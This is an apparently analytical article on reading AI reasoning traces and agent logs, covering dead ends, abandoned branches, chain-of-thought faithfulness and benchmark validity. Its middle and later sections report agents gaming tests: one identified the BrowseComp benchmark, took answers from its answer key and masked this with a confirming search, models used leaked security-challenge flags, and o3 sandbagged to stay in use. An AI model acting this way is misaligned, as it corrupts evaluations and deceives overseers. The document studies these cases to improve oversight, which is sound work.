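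Restoring the files to s0 may therefore not give agent B a fresh start. With the failed patch still in its context, its next attempt could be less likely to succeed than a first attempt from the same files. The results for summaries are relevant to compaction. For DeepSeek R1, a summary kept most of the benefit of removing the branch. For gpt-oss-120b, summarizing the first branch kept only 1.5 of the 8.4 points gained by removing it. A scaffold may therefore help a model by shortening its dead ends, but the overseer still needs the original text.

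The experiment is weaker evidence about dead ends in general. All 240 answers were wrong, and a failed branch in a wrong answer is more likely to be harmful. In a correct answer, the same kind of branch may have helped by ruling something out. Feng and colleagues also didn't remove successful passages of similar length for comparison. Their result shows that a dead end can cause an error and how large the effect was in runs that had already failed. It doesn't show that the average dead end makes an answer worse.

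### Leaving a branch that could have worked

In the ten-step example, the model abandoned one hopeless branch and one good one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) can tell the two kinds apart in *ARBOR* because they use puzzles for which a program can calculate whether a correct solution is still possible. The puzzles are logic grids, the 24 Game and planning tasks such as stacking blocks in a given order. Most of the results come from 11,718 trajectories of Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

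In their method, a language model labels what each reasoning step does, such as deriving a result, assuming something, checking it or rejecting it. A program with fixed rules then replays these operations to build a tree and works out at each node whether a correct solution is still reachable. If one is, and the reasoning model leaves that branch, the program records a branch abandonment. Leaving a branch from which no correct solution is reachable counts as a justified switch.

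The model abandoned at least one branch in 47% of trajectories. These trajectories were about as likely to end in a wrong answer as others of the same length on the same kind of puzzle (odds ratio 1.07, where 1 means no difference; 95% interval 0.95 to 1.20). The drawback was the tokens used. In the median case, the model spent 21% of its trajectory elsewhere before returning to the branch, or before the end if it never returned. It returned in 43% of cases on the logic grids, 71% on the 24 Game and 22% on the planning tasks. When it didn't return, it often found another route.

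The model returned to a good branch much less often after explicitly rejecting it for a false reason: 21% of the time on the logic grids, 18% on the 24 Game and 1.5% on the planning tasks. These rejections wasted a median of 37.5% of the trajectory. A log entry marked "ruled out" can therefore be a mistake that the model is unlikely to correct, and reviewers can look for it by checking the reason for closing the branch.

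Feng and colleagues find that failed branches lower accuracy, while Li and colleagues find that abandoning a branch mostly doesn't. Applying both measures to the same ten steps removes part of the disagreement.

| Measure | Result for the ten-step example |
|---|---|
| Failed-step fraction (Feng and colleagues) | 0.4, because steps 2 to 5 are failed attempts |
| Tree shape (Jiang and colleagues) | Three branches from the root, with a trained network to judge whether the whole tree looks like that of a wrong answer |
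| Backtracking steps (Salimi and colleagues) | From none to two, depending on whether the labeling model thinks the text admits an error |
| Branch abandonment (Li and colleagues) | One, at step 6, where the model leaves a branch that could still reach 24 |

The two groups also treat length differently. A model that spends a fifth of its tokens on abandoned branches writes a longer chain, and longer chains fail more often. Li and colleagues compare only chains of equal length, which sensibly isolates the effect of abandonment but excludes any harm from the extra text. Feng and colleagues removed that extra text in the editing experiment.

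Where the two studies measure similar things, they agree. Li and colleagues found that the share of tokens off the path to the final answer was higher in wrong answers than in right ones on all three kinds of puzzle: 52% against 38% on the logic grids, 82% against 64% on the 24 Game, and 93% against 86% on the planning tasks. Among runs on the same question, those that ran out of tokens had spent about twice as much text in regions with no way to a solution as those that finished. On the 24 Game, the median wrong run went back to such regions ten times, and the median right run twice. When the model resumed work on a branch it had rejected, it didn't announce the change 97% of the time. This fits the idea that a dead end continues to influence the model after the model has left it. Neither study tested whether removing a branch that could have worked helps as much as removing a hopeless one.

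A complete, correct solution appeared at some point in 14.8% of the failed trajectories on the planning tasks, 17.3% on the logic grids and 30.8% on the 24 Game. On average, about half of the tokens in these runs came after the solution, and most of the runs then ended in a wrong answer or ran out of budget. The trajectories show that the model could solve these puzzles but didn't recognise or keep the solution. An evaluator who saw only the final answers would wrongly conclude that it wasn't capable of solving them.

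ARBOR's abandonment labels are its least certain. Human annotators confirmed 14 of the 44 abandonment flags they could judge, or 32%, partly because the text seldom shows whether a branch could still have worked. Searching for words such as "alternatively" did slightly worse, at 27%. Half of the steps the search flagged left a branch that was already hopeless, so an alert based on such words would penalise good decisions as often as bad ones.

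For most agent tasks, no program can calculate whether an abandoned branch could still have led to success. An overseer could estimate this by restarting the agent several times from a state snapshot of the branch and counting how often it succeeds, much as Feng and colleagues did with text. This would take the compute of the extra runs, and the estimate would apply only to that agent, since another might finish a branch that it can't.

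### Chains with too few dead ends

A low failed-step fraction can also be a bad sign. Jiang and colleagues identified the parts of each tree that most influenced their network's prediction of an error, and sorted them into four patterns. Two involve too much activity: many explorations or checks from a single node, and many passages that work on the same step. In the other two, the model does too little, either following a nearly straight path to a much deeper step or jumping over several steps without working through them. Jiang and colleagues report counts of these patterns for 100 wrong answers but not for right ones, so the size of the added risk is unclear.

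How much branching is too much or too little depends on the task. In Jiang and colleagues' trees, a DeepSeek model solved math problems by backtracking repeatedly and going deeper each time, wrote code in wide parallel branches, and answered knowledge questions with hardly any branching. The tree alone distinguished math answers from science answers 84% of the time, while length did no better than guessing. Models differ just as much, and the network could tell this DeepSeek model's math answers from Grok 3 mini's 93% of the time. An overseer would therefore have to compare a chain with others from the same model on similar tasks, not with a fixed limit.

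An experiment by Salimi and colleagues shows models revising their answers too little. Eight models had to name the group behind a cyberattack, giving an answer after each of four to six turns as 15 to 25 pieces of evidence arrived. In 78.5% of 400 episodes, the model named the same group every time. Only 7 episodes went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and 2 went from right to wrong. The best model was right in 44% of its episodes, so most of the unchanged answers were wrong. The smallest model revised more often, changing its answer in 48% of episodes, but never reached the right one.

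In such cases, the error lies in the branch that the model kept. Li and colleagues measured this by looking for infeasible derivations, which are steps that the results established so far don't permit. On the 24 Game, the path to the final answer contained at least one such step in 65% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones. The shares were 79% and 13% on the planning tasks, and 35% and 15% on the logic grids. The model's own later checks caught fewer than a third of these steps. Salimi and colleagues similarly found that, from the first steps, wrong chains in their tasks contained more claims that the reasoning later contradicted without resolving the conflict. Counting dead ends would not detect these problems, so an overseer who uses the FSF to decide which answers to check should also check some with a low score.

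### What the text leaves out

All these counts depend on the assumption that the text records the search. Feng and colleagues state this assumption but do not test it. Salimi and colleagues describe the text as model output that may not match the model's internal computation.

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. One way to test this is to change the text and see whether the final answer changes. If it stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the text. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, and found that this dependence varied widely between tasks. By this standard, the editing experiment is encouraging for people who read the reasoning, because removing a failed branch clearly changed the models' later answers.

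A model's written reasoning may still be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint at an answer. When the hint changed a model's choice, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Feng and colleagues calculated failed-step fractions for both models. The test concerned hints, not dead ends, and a model may be more open about an approach that failed than about a hint it used. But if a model can leave out what decided its answer, it can presumably also leave out an option it rejected.

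For an agent, the log of actions partly makes up for this. If agent B's reasoning had never mentioned the edited test, the log would still contain the edit. But an idea that was never acted on, such as r3 or a forbidden shortcut that a model considers and rejects, doesn't appear in that log. Training or instructions that reward a model for acceptable-looking reasoning can also lead it to omit what a monitor is looking for, so a clean chain of thought is weak evidence that nothing happened.

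Many readers never see the original text. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it hid the raw reasoning and showed users a summary. Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in full, but with Claude 4 in 2025 it began using a smaller model to condense long passages. A summary of the ten-step example might read, "I tried two other products first, then found that 4 × (5 + 3 − 2) works." A reader would learn that there were dead ends, but couldn't calculate the FSF or notice that 2 × (3 + 4 + 5) was also a solution.

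Summarized reasoning can distort research too. Salimi and colleagues found explicit backtracking in only 1 of 684 traces from GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. The model may rarely backtrack, or the traces may be summaries that leave backtracking out. One trace they print is a few sentences long, has a bold title and describes the model weighing the candidates, which suggests that it is a summary. If the traces are summaries, the count reflects how OpenAI's software condenses text more than how the model searches.

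Even the raw reasoning text may not show how much the newest models searched. In September 2026, OpenAI described the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, as less monitorable, meaning that it is a poorer guide to what the model is doing. The evidence for the FSF comes from models released in 2025, whose reasoning text was often long and openly exploratory. In a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, a low FSF could mean either that the model searched little or that it wrote down little of its search.

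### Backtracking inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of search in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. They collect activations from just before the model backtracks and from other points in the text, then calculate the average difference between the two sets. They can add this difference, called a direction, to the model's activations or subtract it to see whether the model's behavior changes.

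In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues used such directions to make small DeepSeek models backtrack more or less often. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives one of these directions from the activations of a Llama model before it had any training in long reasoning. Adding the direction produces backtracking in a version of the model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, but not in the original. At least in these models, backtracking has an internal cause that researchers can find and change, and isn't just a habit of writing "Wait".

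Activations may also show that a model already has the right answer while it is still searching. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to predict whether an intermediate answer was correct. Stopping once the probe gave an answer a high enough probability of being correct reduced token use by 24% without lowering accuracy. Stopping early might also preserve the correct solution in some of the runs where Qwen3-8B found one and then lost it, if the probe works on those puzzles.

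None of these methods produces a list of the branches. A direction can indicate that a model is about to turn back, but not what it is abandoning or why. *Topology of Reasoning* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by grouping sentences with similar activations into nodes and connecting the nodes in the order the model visits them. But as Li and colleagues point out, such nodes carry no symbolic content, so someone still has to reread the text to learn what each one stands for. These methods also require access to the model's internals, which outside auditors of commercial models usually lack.

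Activations may be most useful for checking the text. If a probe detected a change of course where the reasoning contained none, a reviewer would know where to look for a missing branch. Li and colleagues propose a related probe, trained on ARBOR's labels, that would fire before a model abandons a good branch. They have some evidence that such moments are predictable. On the 24 Game, a classifier given the state of the tree scored 0.91 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) at distinguishing steps where the model abandoned a branch from similar steps where it could have done so but didn't. However, that classifier used the written steps, and they haven't yet built the probe that uses activations.

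## A web search that failed hundreds of times before it changed course

Most dead ends in an agent's web search are queries that return nothing useful and pages that are about something else. In early 2026, Anthropic found a run in which Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, made hundreds of unsuccessful searches. The agent then guessed that its question came from a test, identified the test, and took the answer from its answer key. The answer was correct, so it was scored as an ordinary success.

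The test was BrowseComp, which measures how well agents find obscure facts online. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes the test's 1,266 questions as hard to solve, with short answers that are easy to verify.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes two set-ups. In the single-agent set-up, the model searches, opens pages and runs code itself, with a limit of 10 million tokens. This run used the multi-agent set-up, where an orchestrator can only start sub-agents and the sub-agents do the research. Anthropic turned off the model's extended thinking for BrowseComp because the model scored better without it, so the reasoning quoted from the run is probably text the model wrote between actions.

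### The run in four phases

The run began as ordinary research. The agent processed about 30 million tokens across dozens of sites and twelve languages, and hundreds of its searches failed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, a news report on Anthropic's findings.

The agent then wrote that it would try "a completely new approach" and that the question might come from GAIA, another benchmark for AI agents. Anthropic reports that the question's "extremely specific nature" made the model suspect that someone had contrived it. The model also considered that the question might have no answer, and that the real test might be whether an AI would admit this. The agent abandoned that branch, which might have led it to report that it couldn't find the answer.

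In the third phase, the agent looked for the source of the question. It worked through a list of known benchmarks, ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and sent sub-agents to investigate others until it identified BrowseComp. Finally, it obtained BrowseComp's protected answer key, looked up the answer, and confirmed it with a normal web search before submitting. On a second question, the agent followed the same steps but submitted the key's answer without checking it.

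The confirming search would mislead anyone who reviewed only the agent's sources, because the pages it found do support the answer. Only the order of events in the transcript shows that the agent had the answer before it ran that search.

*Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026), an entry in a personal news digest, reports that one run used about 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median. If this is the run that The Decoder describes, about three quarters of the tokens went on ordinary searching. Sub-agents must have used nearly all of the run's tokens, because Anthropic limited the orchestrator to 1 million. An auditor with only the orchestrator's transcript would therefore have less than 3% of the run. The scaffold compacted the orchestrator's context whenever it reached 50,000 tokens, so by the time the agent changed course, it was probably working from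 summaries of most of its failures.

The order of events suggests that the failed searches led the agent to suspect it was being tested. But the question's wording may have mattered as much, since an oddly specific question is hard to answer and easy to recognise as a test item. An evaluator could separate these effects by restarting the agent from snapshots saved after 10, 100 and 300 failed searches on the same question, and counting how often it turned its attention to the test.

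Anthropic doesn't classify the behavior as a security problem, because no one had restricted how the model could search, but it is concerned about how far a model might go to complete a task. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a public monitor with AI-generated text, lists the case as a hazard rather than an incident because it caused no harm. Anthropic's view depends on what the agent had permission to do, so a log should include the agent's instructions as well as its actions.

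### Reconciling the counts

The published figures for this case count different things.

| Number of problems | Share of 1,266 | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16% | The agent identified the test and used its answer key |
| 16 | 1.26% | The agent tried the same route and failed |
| 11 | 0.87% | Multi-agent answers that came from benchmark material by any route, including the two above |
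| 3 | 0.24% | Single-agent answers from benchmark material that Anthropic's first check had missed |

The Decoder gives the rates of this behavior in the two set-ups as 0.87% and 0.24%. However, 0.87% of 1,266 is 11, the number of "unintended solutions" that Anthropic lists for the multi-agent run, and only two of those involved the model working out which test it was taking. The multi-agent rate is 3.7 times the single-agent rate, but this comparison is unreliable because the three single-agent cases are only the additional ones that an improved check found. Any cases the first check caught would raise the single-agent rate.

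Anthropic corrected both scores on 6 March 2026. For the multi-agent run, it blocked the leaked material and reran the 11 problems. The agent answered eight correctly, so its total fell from 1,099 to 1,096 and its score from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the single-agent run, Anthropic marked the three answers wrong, which lowered the total from 1,063 to 1,060 and the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. If it had also marked all 11 multi-agent answers wrong, that score would have been 85.94%, and the multi-agent lead would have shrunk from 2.8 points to 2.2. Rerunning the problems is the better guide to what the agent can do, since it could evidently answer most of them without the leaks. The score barely changes under either method, so someone who saw only the scores would have no reason to read the transcripts.

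The 16 failed attempts are even harder to see from outside. In four of them, the agent searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable answer, which a grader would record as an ordinary failure. The agent tried this approach on 18 problems and succeeded on two, so an overseer who counted only successes would underestimate the number of attempts by a factor of nine. Technical obstacles in the tools and files stopped the other attempts, rather than any reluctance by the agent, so a more capable agent with the same inclination could succeed more often.

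### What the first check missed

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, the improved check also found nine single-agent answers that the first check had missed. Correcting for them lowered the model's score from 74.72% to 74.01%. For both models, Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration, so the scores for other configurations may still include such answers.

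Anthropic says it looks for leaks on another test, Humanity's Last Exam, with an automated reader, a language model that searches or labels transcripts too long for people to read. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads every transcript and flags any in which the agent may have retrieved an answer from a page about the test. People then review each flagged transcript, which removes false alarms but doesn't catch leaks that the automated reader missed. On this test too, an improved version of the automated reader later found three more cases.

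In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how many leaks such a reader misses. They ran agents on six medical benchmarks, mainly using Tongyi Deep Research, an open system whose searches, visited pages and reasoning they could inspect. A language model judged whether the retrieved text gave away the answer. Compared with human labels on one benchmark, it found 83.3% of the leaks and raised no false alarms. On a larger benchmark, people checked only the cases it flagged and confirmed about 95% of them, so that check didn't measure how many leaks it missed.

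The same study shows why a list of web addresses is a poor substitute for the text of the pages. For 994 of the 2,450 medical questions in MedXpertQA, the agent's searches returned addresses that suggested a benchmark or exam site. The agent retrieved an explicit answer for only 23 of those 994. An auditor who had only the addresses would see about 43 suspicious questions for every real leak.

An agent can come across a leaked answer while researching the subject of a question, or it can go looking for the test, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. The text of a page shows that the agent found a leaked answer, but an auditor needs at least the earlier queries to tell whether it was looking for one.

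### Logs that hold only queries

Companies that provide search to agents often have little more than the queries. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 14.44 million requests that agents sent to DeepResearchGym, an open search service for research, between June and December 2025. Each log entry contains the query, the time, the client's internet address, the collection searched and a few settings. It doesn't identify the agent or include its reasoning, the documents it received or its final answer.

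The log also doesn't mark where one task ends and the next begins. Ning and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether two queries from the same address belonged to the same task, and they always started a new session after a gap of more than ten minutes. This produced 3.97 million sessions, nearly half of which contain a single query. For sessions of two to ten queries, a language model compared each query with the next and gave the change one of four labels. A second model chose the same label for 95% of a sample of 2,000 pairs. The last two columns of the table give averages for each label.

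| Label | Example | Share of changes | Overlap between the two sets of results | New terms found in earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialization (adds constraints) | "Recent climate data Durban" to "Average temperature in Durban 2025" | 22% | 23% | 78% |
| Generalization (removes constraints) | "Key events that ended Hitler's dictatorship" to "Hitler's dictatorship" | 9% | 23% | 53% |
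| Exploration (moves to a related aspect) | "Headquarters of Oberoi Hotels" to "Parent company of Oberoi Hotels" | 37% | 7% | 70% |
| Repetition (rewords the query) | "Handi-Snacks parent company" to "Who owns Handi-Snacks" | 32% | 78% | 21% |

These labels can show some of the branches in a search. In one session, an agent narrowed a search on Napoleon's campaigns to Italy in 1796, removed that detail, and then turned to the Egyptian expedition. Ning and colleagues call this kind of generalization lightweight backtracking. Nearly half of all generalizations came right before a specialization. A series of repetitions suggests a dead end. In fact-seeking sessions, repetition rose to 43% of changes by the ninth step.

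Ning and colleagues propose that software could respond to such a loop by forcing a change of strategy or calling in a person. The BrowseComp run is a reason to prefer calling in a person, because the agent changed strategy by itself after many failures, and it was the new strategy that needed supervision.

A query log would have recorded part of that change. The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* reports that the agent began using phrases such as "puzzle question", "AI benchmark question" and "LLM evaluation" in its searches. The table compares what an overseer could learn from each type of record.

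| Event in the BrowseComp run | Final answer | Query log | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of searches fail | Nothing | The queries, but not whether the results helped | The queries, the results and the agent's response |
| The agent suspects a test | Nothing | The new search phrases | The phrases and the reason for the suspicion |
| It considers that the question may have no answer | Nothing | Nothing, unless it searched for the idea | The idea, in the agent's words |
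| It rules out GAIA | Nothing | Perhaps some searches for GAIA | The comparison with 122 questions |
| It uses the answer key | A correct answer | Perhaps searches for the benchmark, but not the use of the key | The use of the key, and whether the agent checked the answer |

Someone would still have to notice the new phrases among hundreds of queries. Ning and colleagues' method would probably miss them, because a run with hundreds of searches is far longer than the sessions they labeled. Their classifier might also have assigned the queries about benchmarks to a new session, because those queries were no longer about the subject of the original question. The failed searches and the change of course would then look like parts of two unrelated tasks.

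### Where a new search term came from

An overseer may also want to know whether an agent is following its evidence or its own guesses. Ning and colleagues estimate this with the Context-driven Term Adoption Rate (CTAR), the share of new words in a query that appear in results the agent has already received:

CTAR = |N ∩ C| / |N|.

N is the set of words in the new query that were not in the previous one, excluding common words such as "the". C is the set of words in the earlier results. Suppose an agent searches for "1907 bridge collapse Canada" and then for "Quebec Bridge chief engineer pension". The new words are "Quebec", "chief", "engineer" and "pension". If the first three appeared in the earlier results and "pension" did not, the CTAR is 3/4 = 0.75.

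The log doesn't store the results, so Ning and colleagues sent the queries again to recover them. This works because DeepResearchGym searches fixed copies of the web. On the live web, pages and rankings change, so an auditor would need a log that saved the results when each search ran.

On average, 54% of new terms appeared somewhere in the earlier results, and 49% appeared in the most recent results alone. The figure for repetitions is low partly because the calculation assigns a CTAR of zero to any query with no new words, such as an exact repeat. Excluding repetitions, the average is about 70%.

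Ning and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't show that the results caused the agent to use a word. In the bridge example, the model may have known from its training that the bridge was in Quebec and would have searched for it regardless of the first results. A low CTAR is also ambiguous, because the measure counts only exact matches and an agent may express what it read in different words.

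When the reasoning is available, a researcher can check whether the key information in a query first appeared there or in a retrieved document. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) does this for agents working on BrowseComp questions with a fixed library of documents. For every model, the key information in more than half of the queries first appeared in the model's reasoning, and the share passed 60% late in the runs.

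This is compatible with the 54% that Ning and colleagues report. If a model writes "this may be the Quebec Bridge" and then finds a page that confirms it, *LiveBrowseComp* attributes the next query to the model, while CTAR counts "Quebec" as a word from the results. The two studies also cover different agents and tasks. The order of guess and evidence is more useful to an overseer, because it distinguishes an agent that discovers an answer from one that looks for support for a guess. Determining that order still depends on the model writing down its guess before it searches.

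Some of those guesses are good. Without any tools, the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When it could search a library with every supporting document removed, its success rate fell to 8.0%. The average for six models fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. According to the study, fruitless searching pulled the models away from correct answers they already had. Some may instead have declined to give an answer they couldn't support, which many users would prefer. A reviewer could tell which happened by checking the transcripts to see whether the correct answer came up and why the model dropped it.

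When agents retrieved supporting documents from the library, the evidence appeared in their reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds in only 25% to 32% of cases, depending on the model. A query log would show that an agent had searched in the right place, but not whether it had used what it found.

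## Benchmark runs in which the score hides what happened

BrowseComp's scoring counted an answer copied from the answer key as a success. Kirgis and colleagues argue that agent benchmarks in general are open to such errors. Benchmark scores influence decisions about funding, releasing and using a model. Anyone who relies on a score assumes that it reflects the agent's ability, that the ability carries over to real work, and that the agent will work safely. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that evaluators must read the logs too, because a pass or fail result alone can't confirm any of these assumptions.

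The authors come from Princeton, UK AISI, Apollo Research, Transluce and other groups. Some have an interest in the conclusion, since Transluce and Meridian Labs make software for reading logs. Their evidence is mostly a collection of published cases, which shows that scores can mislead in many ways but not how often they do.

### Four ways a score can mislead

A benchmark score can overstate an agent's ability. Cybench is a set of 40 security challenges in which the agent must find a hidden string, called a flag. NIST, the US standards agency, found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge with material from the internet, and one in which o3 did. In one of the GPT-5 cases, the model downloaded a write-up of the challenge and submitted the flag it contained.

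A score can also understate ability. UK AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts from the institute's own tests and reports refusals and faulty tool use. Some models refused security tasks outright, and others stopped working on them. The benchmark records both as failures, so an evaluator could conclude that a model is incapable of an attack that it had declined to attempt.

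An accurate score may still not predict how useful an agent will be. According to a study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, software project maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests, for reasons that included poor code quality and disregard for the project's standards. The study is stronger evidence of the problem with scores than of the need for logs, because a maintainer can judge finished code without a log.

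Finally, a passing score can hide dangerous conduct. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of web agents that managed code repositories and online shops under a written policy. The agents broke the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

### Misconduct that an agent considered and dropped

A score can hide actions that an agent considered but did not take. In one case that Kirgis and colleagues cite, o3 considered deliberately underperforming on a test of its abilities, then answered honestly. The grader would have received the same answer from a model that had never considered underperforming. In other runs, o3 did underperform on science questions, apparently so that its developers would keep it in use.

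Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found more examples when they ran agents 21,730 times across nine benchmarks. One of these, AssistantBench, sets research tasks on the live web, and in eight cases an agent came across the official answer online. GPT-4.1 found one in a summary of a research paper, decided not to use it and continued the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found another in the benchmark's published dataset and also continued without it.

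How far an abandoned act should reassure an overseer depends on what stopped it.

| Run | What stopped the act | What an overseer may infer |
|---|---|---|
| o3 considers underperforming, then answers honestly | The model's own choice | The plan occurs to the model, and this time the model rejected it |
| o3 searches a task's metadata for a leaked solution | It found nothing | The model was willing to use the shortcut, and nothing suggests restraint |
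| GPT-4.1 finds the official answer and doesn't use it | The model's own choice | The model showed restraint, but it had already seen the answer |

The agent behaved well in the GPT-4.1 run, but the run is poor evidence of ability, because an agent that has seen the answer can more easily find support for it. An evaluator measuring research skill should discard or repeat the run. NIST takes a similar approach to completed shortcuts. Its definition of cheating isn't limited to breaking explicit rules, and it doesn't try to establish what the model knew. That works for deciding whether a score is valid. But when an agent considers an act and drops it, the score may be valid, and the overseer needs to know the agent's reasons.

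One such run can show that a model can think of a plan and reject it, but not how reliably it rejects it. Suppose that two agents each take a forbidden shortcut in 100 of 100,000 runs. The first thinks of the shortcut in only those 100 runs and takes it every time. The second thinks of it in 2,000 runs and rejects it in 1,900. If a change to the prompt makes the second agent reject the shortcut only half the time, it will take it in 1,000 runs. The first will stay at 100 because it already takes the shortcut whenever it thinks of it. Before the change, a count of only completed shortcuts would make the two agents look equally risky. Counting abandoned ones too would reveal the difference, provided that the models write down what they consider.

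### Good work in runs that failed

Abandoned branches can also contain work that deserved credit but received none. Agents on AssistantBench are instructed not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the information it needed but gave no answer because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient. These runs were scored as inability, even though the agent was being cautious as instructed.

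On SciCode, where agents write scientific programs, every agent completed fewer than 10% of the tasks. The tasks have subtasks, and agents solved at least one subtask in 50.2% of the runs in which they wrote a test for their own code and passed it, compared with 26.9% of the other runs. Kirgis and colleagues regard this as progress that the final score misses. But part of the gap exists because the first group includes only runs whose code passed the agent's test, and working code is more likely to pass.

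Counting the failures in a run would reveal little, since at least one tool call failed in 97.7% of the unsuccessful SciCode runs and in all the successful ones. Recovery may be more informative. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, agents succeeded in 28.8% of the runs where they failed to find a file and then found it with a revised search, compared with 9.7% of the other runs. Kapoor and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether fixing a given failure would have led to success or just to the next error. To find out, they would have to correct each error and rerun the agent from a state snapshot, which they couldn't afford.

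### Faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues tested their argument on τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 customer-service tasks from the company Sierra. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. The agent talks to the customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow the airline's written policy.

The usual score is pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all five of five trials. It is much stricter than pass@5, which credits a task if the agent solves it at least once. If an agent has a 70% chance of success on every trial, its expected pass@5 is 99.8%, but its expected pass^5 is only 0.7⁵, or 17%. When there are more than five trials, the general formula is

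pass^k = (1/T) × Σ C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k).

T is the number of tasks, nᵢ is the number of trials on task i, and cᵢ is the number that succeeded. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. A task with nine successes in ten trials contributes C(9, 5) / C(10, 5) = 126/252 = 0.5, because half of all possible sets of five trials exclude the one failure.

The researchers had logs from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They looked for faulty tasks in three steps.

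1. They looked for tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time, and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse.
2. They gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the instructions, log, submission and official answer for failed runs. The models judged whether the agent had failed or the task was at fault.
3. They checked each task themselves.

They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one of these, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed the price but not the cabin. The other eight had ambiguous instructions, which often caused the simulated user to make mistakes. One simulated user canceled a booking when it should have asked for a travel certificate, and another confused the direction of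 a flight. An agent that served these customers correctly would fail, and the reason would appear only in the conversation.

Without the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The original score was therefore lower than the new one by

(40.0 − 20.8) / 40.0 = 48%,

which is the basis for the claim that the benchmark under-elicited performance (drew out less than the agents could do) by nearly 50%. Measured from the original score, the same change is an increase of 92%, so Kirgis and colleagues also say that the score roughly doubled.

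Nearly all of the increase comes from removing 25 faulty tasks that almost no agent could pass five times in a row. These tasks made up half of the original set. If the sound half averages 40.0% and the whole set averages 20.8%, the faulty half must average 1.6%, so removing it nearly doubles the score.

The corrected figure may be too high, because the search for faulty tasks began with those that agents failed, and the two models had instructions to stop if a run had passed. A task that rewards the wrong action could therefore have escaped notice. The 25 remaining tasks may also be easier or harder than the faulty ones would be if repaired. The study shows convincingly that half of the benchmark was unfit for use, but 40.0% is only a rough estimate of what the agents can do.

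A team at Amazon had independently flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which are among the 25. Princeton's leaderboard page for *τ-bench (airline, original)* also reports 24 faulty tasks, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26.

Logs had already exposed an error in the opposite direction on the same benchmark. After spending about $1,000 on runs, Kapoor and colleagues discovered that the official example agent's prompt included tasks from the test, and they discarded those results.

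Kirgis and colleagues then asked whether agents with similar scores would do equally well with real customers, who may push for exceptions. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated user presses the agent to break the policy. The team used a model to search the logs for cases where the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Thirteen tasks are too few to measure the ratio precisely, but a difference of that size would matter to an airline choosing between the two.

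### Four principles for reading logs

The paper distills its method into four principles.

1. **Define a validity target.** The evaluator first decides whether to test if the score reflects ability, if the ability carries over to real use, or if the agent acted dangerously. This determines how much proof the analysis needs.
2. **Confirm that the essential pieces are present.** Nobody can judge whether an agent took a forbidden shortcut without the full instructions it received.
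3. **Get reliable labels and check them against human judgment.** The evaluator starts with a broad question, reads examples and narrows the question into a written rubric. People then check the labels, ideally on transcripts that played no part in writing the rubric.
4. **Quantify the link between labels and outcomes.** The evaluator first compares how common a behavior is in passing and failing runs. A claim that the behavior caused the outcome needs an experiment.

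One result from Kapoor and colleagues shows why the fourth principle requires care. On AssistantBench, their automated reader found an environmental barrier, such as a browser crash, in 56.4% of failed runs and 2.3% of successful ones. Much of this gap comes from the rubric's definition, which applied the label only to runs that ended without a final answer, and such runs can hardly succeed. The gap is therefore weaker evidence that crashes cause failures than it first appears.

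### Three objections

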